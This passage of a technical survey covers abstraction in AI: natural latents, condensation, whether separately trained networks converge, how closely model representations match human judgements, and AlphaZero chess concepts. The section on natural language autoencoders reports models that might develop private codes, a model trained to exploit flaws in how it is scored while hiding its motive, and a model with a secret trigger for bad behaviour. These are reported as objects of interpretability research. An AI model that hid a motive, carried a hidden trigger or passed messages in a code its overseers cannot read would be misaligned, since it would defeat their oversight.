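- *Redundancy*: each observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Suppose an agent hears footsteps behind a door and sees a shadow under it, and each happens exactly when a person is there. "Person behind the door" is then a natural latent. Either clue reveals whether someone is there, and once the agent knows that, the shadow doesn't help it predict the footsteps.

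The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. When both conditions hold exactly, the argument is short:

1. Let Λ mediate and let Λ′ be redundant, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′.
2. Fix the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are also always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
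4. Fixing Λ therefore fixes Λ′, which means Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate. If Alice's latent is also redundant, their theorem implies that she can work it out from Bob's latent, whichever one he uses.

No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once it is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, or X₂. Alice can work out her latent from Bob's in both cases only if hers is redundant. When both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's latent from their own.

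The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, though it may be long or hard to find. For example, if Bob's latent is a complete recording of the footsteps, "person behind the door" can be computed from it, but Bob may have no separate concept of a person. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### How much error the theorem allows

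Real observations are noisy, so the theorem also has an approximate version. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits that the observations still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one observation, taking the worse of the two. The theorem then becomes

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

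Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She does the same with another 1,000 flips. Here Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, but the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, where the two batches' medians can differ. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is three times too large but still informative.

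The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of these remain once the median is known. For example, 900 heads in the first batch suggest about 900 in the second, but the median only shows that most flips were heads, which would also be true of 510. The bias explains the whole connection between the batches, and either batch gives a good estimate of it, so it is an approximate natural latent. The quality of the approximation depends on how finely the agent records the bias, because a very precise value is hard to recover from one batch and a coarse one leaves some of the connection unexplained.

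Temperature is the standard physical example. If we divide a gas in equilibrium into chunks much larger than a molecule and much smaller than the container, we can estimate the temperature precisely from any one chunk. Because the molecules move chaotically, distant chunks are nearly independent in every other respect. Temperature should therefore be close to a natural latent, although Wentworth and Lorell argue this informally and do not calculate the errors.

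The approximation can quickly become useless as the clues get less reliable. Suppose a person is behind the door half the time, and the footsteps and the shadow are each wrong 1% of the time, independently. Each clue then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the person is there, and the bound is 0.16 bits. If each clue is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is 0.94 bits. The person's presence is only 1 bit of information, so Bob's latent might reveal almost nothing about it.

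### What the agents must already share

An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent given some fact that each determines with certainty. The 10% clues share about 0.3 bits of information, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty, so they have no exact natural latent.

The result also depends on how the agents divide up what they observe. In the noiseless version of the example, suppose their two observations are "footsteps" and "whether the footsteps and the shadow agree". These contain the same information as before, but because the clues always agree, the second observation never varies and the two are independent. The only natural latent is now a constant, so the person is no longer one of the guaranteed concepts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can settle on a division, and usually picture the parts as separated in space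 or time.

Agents with different experience will also rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only on the probabilities of the observations in question, so they may disagree about everything else. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, points out that natural latents and condensation both assume that the agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive further shared concepts from those.

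### Sorting information by the questions it answers

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many latents instead of one. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an imaginary information desk, whose clerks know nothing but have a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

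A single, fully compressed notebook takes up the least space, but the clerk has to fetch all of it for every question. If each question has its own notebook, the clerk fetches the same material twice whenever two answers overlap. It is better to put the shared material in its own notebook, such as one on differential equations tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to count. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under different filing systems, with a single compressed notebook included for comparison.

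| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. If the topic is filed under too few words, the notebook for word 1 needs its own extra copy.

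In the theory itself, the notebooks are latents and the answers are the given variables. Let Λ_B be the latent that contributes to exactly the variables in the set B. The conditioned score for a set of questions A is the total information in every latent that contributes to any of them:

$$\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}H\big(\Lambda_B\mid \Lambda_C \text{ for all } C\supsetneq B\big)\;\ge\;H(X_A)$$

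The score counts only the information each latent adds to the broader latents above it, because a clerk who fetches a specific notebook always fetches the broader ones too. The score is never lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if its score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

According to *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), this is possible when two conditions hold. Each latent must be recoverable from any single variable it contributes to, just as any one word reveals the topic. Each latent must also depend on the others only through the broader latents above it. The definition of a condensation already requires that the latents contributing to a variable be enough to reconstruct it.

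### What two good condensations have in common

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. A latent in one, together with all the broader latents above it, contains exactly the same information as the matching set of latents in the other. An approximate version holds for nearly perfect condensations, but recovering one set may require a slightly larger set from the other condensation, because information can leak into neighbouring concepts.

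The theorem applies to bundles, so individual latents can differ. In the word example, one agent might record each word as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Another might use the same code for animals but reverse it for tools. Both condensations are perfect, but one agent's code for a word gives no information about the other's unless the topic is also known. The agents must agree on the topic, but they can encode the remaining information differently, so the theorem does not guarantee disentanglement.

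Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, arranged as two groups of two. Clusters in the same group have nearby centres, and all four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or slanted to the left or right. The authors compare three models:

- One model generates each point from all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on a question about all 36 points, but a question about the last point alone requires everything that went into the previous 35.
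- Another feeds a single random vector into a neural network that outputs all the points. It also scores well only on the question about all 36, because every smaller question requires the whole vector.
- The third has separate latents for the shared shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the noise in each point. It scores much better on most small questions.

Even the third model is imperfect, because one point does not show exactly where its cluster's centre is. The score exceeds the minimum by the uncertainty that remains about the relevant latents once the answers are known. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations are enough to determine each latent.

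A natural latent is similar to a condensation with only two levels, one notebook for everything the observations share and one for the remaining details of each. Gillen and Chiang prove that any approximate natural latent yields an approximate condensation of this kind, with up to twice the error. Conversely, combining all of a condensation's latents that contribute to more than one observation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, one that can still be recovered when any single observation is left out. It is a full natural latent only if no smaller group of observations shares anything extra. The clusters in this example fail this test because points in the same cluster also share a centre. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations.

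### Where the match is looser

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a case where two reasonable descriptions do not match one to one. A walker moves up or down at random, and the observations are its positions over time. One agent describes the walk by the position halfway through, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another agent divides the walk at different times. Neither division is more correct. A variable in one description has no single counterpart in the other, but a few of the other's variables together nearly determine it.

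Eisenstat suspects that similar problems arise in visual scenes, where a tree and its branches overlap in scale. If this is typical, two minds may have most of the same information about a scene without having the same list of concepts.

The theory has other limits. Demski notes that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the score ignores how much computation is needed. An agent with a good score might therefore need an impractical amount of time to use its concepts. The theory also gives no method for finding a good condensation.

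Kirchner tested whether the score can at least compare existing methods. He took features from language models, converted each to a yes/no fact, and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven known concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement. On the openings of children's stories, they also beat principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which activity varies most.

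PCA did by far the best on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared twice. The autoencoder was allowed four features and used them to detect four individual words. Each of those words was present only about 2% of the time, so the four features together give only about 0.6 bits of information on which word it was. Each PCA feature covered about 20% of the words, so four of them can give up to 2.9 bits. On random passages from the web, no method found anything that word positions shared. Kirchner thinks this is because word positions were used as the observations, and suggests that phrases might work better.

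This shows that the score can rank representations, but Kirchner did not test the central claim that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts. One could test it by training two autoencoders with different random seeds and comparing their highest-scoring features.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is mostly because the minds are similar. An agent with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop will not form the concept "laptop". An agent with unlimited memory does not need abstractions at all.

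The essay's most careful example isolates the effect of goals. Two agents see the same 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and can flip any pixel by moving a cursor to it. Both must use short programs. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it learns "top half" and "bottom half". The other earns points for black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square and white ones around it, so it learns "middle" and "rim". The agents have the same senses, world and memory limits, but they learn different abstractions because their goals differ. The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to minds that share goals as well, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

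In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the hypothesis replies that it concerns agents with broad capabilities. Such agents handle many kinds of problems, so they need nearly all of the natural abstractions in their environment, or the ability to learn them when needed. People, for example, cannot see radio waves or infrared light but learned to use both concepts as their science advanced. A narrow agent uses only some of the abstractions, and its senses and goals influence which ones. The defender accepts that capable, general agents with different goals and different abstractions would count against the hypothesis. Another reply is that if both pixel agents are on the same board, each has a reason to learn the other's concepts, because they help to predict which pixels will change.

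These replies make the hypothesis testable, but they also mean that it predicts little about a narrow agent. In the pixel game, the pixels start out random and independent, so they share no information and there is no natural latent for the agents to agree on. The game is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem about natural latents, but it does show that a useful abstraction need not be a natural one.

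The door problem is a sharper example. Suppose the agent tries the actions *fetch key*, *open* and *wait* at random for a long time before it walks anywhere. Whatever the situation was at the start, the agent then almost certainly has the key, the door is open and nobody is behind it. Only the colour of the wall carries over from the first state to the last. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in this kind of situation, where one part of a state persists and the rest is lost. Wall colour is therefore the natural latent between the two states, but it is the one fact that has no bearing on anything the agent can do, and the three-way grouping that supports perfect planning leaves it out.

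An abstraction therefore doesn't have to be natural to be useful to a particular agent, and being natural doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. The argument for convergence is stronger for agents that face many different tasks, since what persists or recurs across the world is more likely to matter for at least one of those tasks.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As evidence, they compared vision models that processed images with language models that processed the captions. For each image, they found the other images that the vision model represented most similarly, and checked whether the language model also represented the matching captions most similarly.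 The overlap was greater for more capable models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate such scores even when two models have nothing in common. They identified two causes:

- *Width*: Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs, most commonly centred kernel alignment (CKA). The score that CKA gives to unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap is much less affected. With k neighbours, unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs.
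- *Depth*: Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the images and captions many times, recalculated the score each time, and found a threshold c that these scores rarely exceeded. They replaced the original score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if s was below c. After this correction, the upward trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

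Later work disputes this conclusion too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The researchers could predict this drop from features of the individual models, without measuring agreement between them. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

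Shi and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of test inputs. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the models must agree on much finer distinctions in the larger test. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several comparisons, so the collapse is at least partly due to the change in scale.

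*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that global structure does converge if we compare which inputs are connected and ignore exact distances. It links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and compares the trees from two models. But every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues checked, about 88% of the links the trees shared were of this kind, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the local comparison of nearest neighbours.

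The best-supported finding is therefore that different models represent the same things as similar, at a fairly coarse scale. This is weaker than the theorems' conclusion, because two models can give every item the same neighbours without sharing any latent that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. The similarity between models can also depend on the stage of computation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a CKA of 0.875 with one another before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, which suggests that they encode a problem similarly and then process it differently.

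Shared training data could explain much of the agreement. Comparing vision with language tests the effect of different senses, but people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and both reflect what people notice. The experiments therefore can't clearly show whether models converge on the world or on a human description of it. They also provide little evidence about agents that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, which are the models an agent would plan with.

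## Can people understand it, and does it match their concepts?

Separately trained networks may converge on the same abstractions even if people can't understand them. Three tests of whether people can understand them are easy to confuse. A similarity test checks whether the agent and people treat the same things as similar. A naming test checks whether someone can put the agent's concepts into words. A teaching test checks whether a person can learn a concept and then use it.

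An abstraction can pass one of these tests and fail another. The agent that remembers whether exactly one of "door open" and "key held" is true groups situations in a way no person would, but one short sentence describes the grouping and anyone could learn it. Conversely, people largely agree on which faces look alike but find it hard to say what makes them alike.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers measure representational alignment by asking people to compare things and then making the same comparisons with the model's internal numbers. Suppose a vision model describes each image with two numbers, one for how animal-like it is and one for how green. A dog gets (2, 0), a lizard (1, 2) and a fern (0, 2). The similarity of two images is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The last column gives ratings people might assign on a scale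 from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Model | Model, greenness divided by 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Dog and fern | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the odd-one-out task, the two most similar items form a pair and the third is the odd one out. The model pairs the lizard with the fern and picks the dog as the odd one out, while people pick the fern. The alignment score is the share of triplets on which the model and people agree. Another common score, the Spearman correlation, compares how the model and people rank all the pairs by similarity. It is 0.5 here because the model reverses the order of people's top two pairs. Dividing the greenness numbers by 4 corrects both scores without changing the information the model has about any image.

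A more capable model does not always have more human-like representations. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classified images more accurately but did not consistently match human similarity judgements better. In language models, by contrast, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger scale and training to follow instructions were both associated with more human-like representations.

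The score also depends on which layer is tested. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), the best match with people was always in the last layer for one type of network, but in the middle layers for another type, which was trained on captioned images. Always testing the last layer would underrate the second type, while always reporting the best layer favours deeper networks, as Gröger and colleagues found for comparisons between models.

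### Does similarity to people help the model?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, made an odd prediction: models that are very similar or very dissimilar to people should learn from few examples better than models in between. In their theory, a teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the fern?" If the student's own representation would reverse a share ε of the answers, the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to

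$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε = 0.1, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one, and with ε = 0.3, about 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5, the answers carry no information. At ε = 0.9, the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them all.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. On paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, the five models most aligned with people were right 62% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 39%, and the five least aligned 51%. Models with high or low alignment also learned better from few examples than those in between, and alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in accuracy after one example per class. The relation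 was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images used to measure alignment.

This supports the curve's shape more than its explanation. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, where the model's similarities are unrelated to people's. The experiment measured distance from the average of the 491 models, which need not be at 50%. Some of the left-hand side of the curve may also come from particular model designs, because all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

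Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested the benefit of high alignment more directly by changing the alignment of existing models. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a model trained on images with captions, and reweight its internal numbers until its odd-one-out choices resemble people's. This used 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 objects. Agreement rose from 44% to 62%, where people's disagreements with one another set a ceiling of about 67%.
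2. Use this "teacher" to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and to estimate how people would answer ten million new triplets.
3. Fine-tune other vision models to reproduce those estimates, including the teacher's uncertainty.

To test the results, they collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain three very different things, fine triplets contain three things of the same kind, and boundary triplets contain two of one kind and one of another. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

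| Triplets | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing gives 33%, so the worst model was barely better than chance on coarse triplets, though the best models already did very well at category boundaries. Before fine-tuning, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture and background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The models can exceed the human score because the target is the majority answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The models also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer to answer.

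The changes also helped with ordinary tasks. Accuracy with only one example per class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set, and accuracy on photographs that most models misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are better evidence of a benefit than a correlation across 491 different models, but they don't test whether a moderately aligned model does worse than a poorly aligned one.

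Other human data can instead lower a model's accuracy. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), fine-tuning a model on recordings of brain activity raised its match with the brain from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other models showed the same pattern. Both changes are small, but they show that making a model more like people does not always make it more capable.

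Coarse similarity to human judgements seems to matter most for understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models and found that how well people could interpret them correlated with this similarity, but not with similarity in fine visual detail. A model can achieve coarse similarity with very little instruction. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained to sort images into only 2 to 64 broad classes matched human similarity judgements better than any other network in the comparison. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to expect that people will recognise a model's broad categories, but it is weak evidence about the distinctions the model makes within them.

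### Turning activity into words

An overseer can't learn from a similarity score what any particular concept is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to get descriptions directly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. At each token, a layer of a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text alone.

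Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the reconstruction serves as the standard. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the input text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded better reconstruction then raised the score to 0.6–0.8, so the text still misses 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

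A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a readable description, because the reader is another copy of the model and the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs without the training on summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To check for hidden codes in the finished systems, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Reconstruction fell much further when they cut the text to two or three sentences, but that also removes content.

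The researchers tested the descriptions' accuracy in several ways. In five kinds of case where they could predict what an activation should contain, accuracy generally rose during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one classification test). They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

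The descriptions can also suggest causes nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its descriptions kept mentioning a Russian speaker long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make them less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An overseer can catch an invented detail about the input by rereading it, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch, so Anthropic's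 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends confirming such findings by other methods.

In one test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With the descriptions but no access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, but those from a later layer mentioned only individual habits.

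Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. The method also takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

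### New chess concepts for grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept that nobody can name. AlphaZero is a good test because it plays chess better than any person and learned without human games. It still arrived at many human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) accurately predicted many standard chess concepts from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for concepts that people lack.

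They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The method compares the continuation it prefers with a worse one, and looks for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfies

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}>v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the better and worse continuations. Such a direction represents something that the better plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that the better plan avoids. The positions came from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas learned late in training.

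Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if another program could learn it. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. It had to learn more from the examples than from random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

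Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved puzzles that called for a concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
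| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but calculating it from the counts gives at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain is still more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

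It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have become more willing to consider strange moves, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. The study included a comparison with random positions for the program that served as a student, but not for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced in this way, and they call the study a proof of concept.

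A concept can be hard to name. In a puzzle for one concept, White moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately. The detour weakens the defence around Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally worth much less. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow queen move and a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The researchers admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster called the idea in the second puzzle "not natural", but improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

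In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned to classify items from machine teachers, and they generally learned more when the teacher's representation was closer to their own. In an analysis after the experiment that varied the teachers' error rates, a teacher with an alignment of 0.8 that was wrong 40% of the time produced about the same results as one with an alignment of 0.3 that made no errors. The benefit of alignment was less clear when the classes formed columns, apparently because many participants expected a different arrangement. So a concept unlike those people normally use may need a better teacher or a more expert student, as the chess concepts did.

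### Should an agent's concepts have to match ours?

The argument for requiring an agent's abstractions to match human concepts is that the agent becomes easier to check. An overseer who groups situations as the agent does can guess which new cases it will treat alike. The gains that Muttenthaler and colleagues measured suggest that requiring a match need not reduce performance, at least for everyday images.

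The objection to requiring a match with human concepts is that it excludes whatever the agent understands better than we do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as areas where human representations may not help, and where a model should match the laws of the system instead. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution against perfect alignment with human judgement, which is inconsistent and varies between people and cultures. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words for them. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. Both words stand for ideas people already had, so these examples provide little evidence about the harder task of giving people a word for an idea that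 only the machine has.

It is more reasonable to require that people can learn a concept than that they already have it, and AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would pass this test. But the evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from four of the world's best chess players, who were shown only concepts that had already been successfully taught to a program. We don't know how many useful concepts this filter discarded, or how well ordinary overseers would learn.

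A mismatch is still worth investigating. Suppose a door can be open with a person behind it, open with nobody there, or closed with nobody there. The three-way grouping makes the closed door the odd one out, while someone worried about collisions would pick the state with the person. That disagreement would alert an overseer to what the agent ignores. But the queen sacrifice would also produce a disagreement, and there the machine is right. In chess, we can settle the disagreement by seeing which plan wins, because winning is the whole aim. Judging the door groupings by reward, however, would favour the agent's, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person is there.

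## Do the criteria agree with one another?

Abel's three requirements conflict with one another: an abstraction should be easy to find, make planning or learning faster, and support near-optimal behaviour. Any one or two of these are trivial to meet, so meeting only one or two is very weak evidence that an abstraction is good.

Abel adds that an abstraction can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and he doubts that any one abstraction is best. The best choice may depend on whether the designer cares most about learning from little data, safety, long-run performance or reliability. The door problem is small enough to show exactly how the ranking of abstractions changes with the criterion.

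### Scoring the door problem

The table compares eight things the agent could record about the door problem. The losses are for deterministic policies, which always act the same way in states the agent can't tell apart. This is why recording only the door loses 0.81 here, while the agent that chose at random between fetching and opening lost 0.14. The person task is the same problem, except that walking into a person earns −1 and ends the episode. The last column is the mutual information gap for three facts (door, key and person), where 1 means that a separate part of the code tracks each fact.

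| What the agent records | Bits | Loss, original task | Loss, person task | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wall colour | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Door | 1 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Three-way grouping | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Three-way grouping; person | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Door; key; person | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Door, key and person, recoded | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
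| All four facts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that records nothing has to repeat one action forever. Its best choice is to walk, which loses 0.9 when the door is closed and the agent has the key. Recording the wall colour doesn't help, although it lets the agent predict with certainty one of the four facts in each next observation. An agent that records only the door can walk when the door is open and try to open it when it is closed, but the agent never gets through if it starts without the key.

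The three-way grouping is the coarsest bisimulation of the original task and loses nothing there, but in the person task it does no better than recording nothing. When the door is open, the agent can't tell whether anyone is behind it. If it walks and someone is there, it gets −1 instead of the 0.9 it would have got by waiting first, a loss of 1.9. If it never walks, its worst loss is 1.0, so the best deterministic policy is to stay put forever. Choosing at random between waiting and walking would reduce the loss to about 0.56. Adding one bit to record whether someone is there removes the loss completely, but the original task doesn't need that bit.

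The recoded version also stores three bits. The first is true when exactly one of "door open" and "person behind door" is true, the second is true when exactly one of "key held" and "person behind door" is true, and the third is true when a person is behind the door. Every combination of door, key and person still has its own code, so the number of bits and both losses stay the same. But no single bit now gives any information about the door or the key. The first bit, for example, is equally likely to be true whether the door is open or closed. The first two bits together show only whether "door open" and "key held" are both true or both false, or whether they differ. The mutual information gap falls from 1 to 0.33, the same as for an agent that records only the door.

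### What renaming the states can change

Like the rate, value loss and bisimulation depend only on which detailed states share a label, so one-to-one relabelling doesn't change them. It doesn't change transfer results either, if the agent learns separately about each abstract state, and it doesn't affect whether a latent meets the two conditions for being natural. But disentanglement, similarity to human judgements and readability all depend on the labels themselves.

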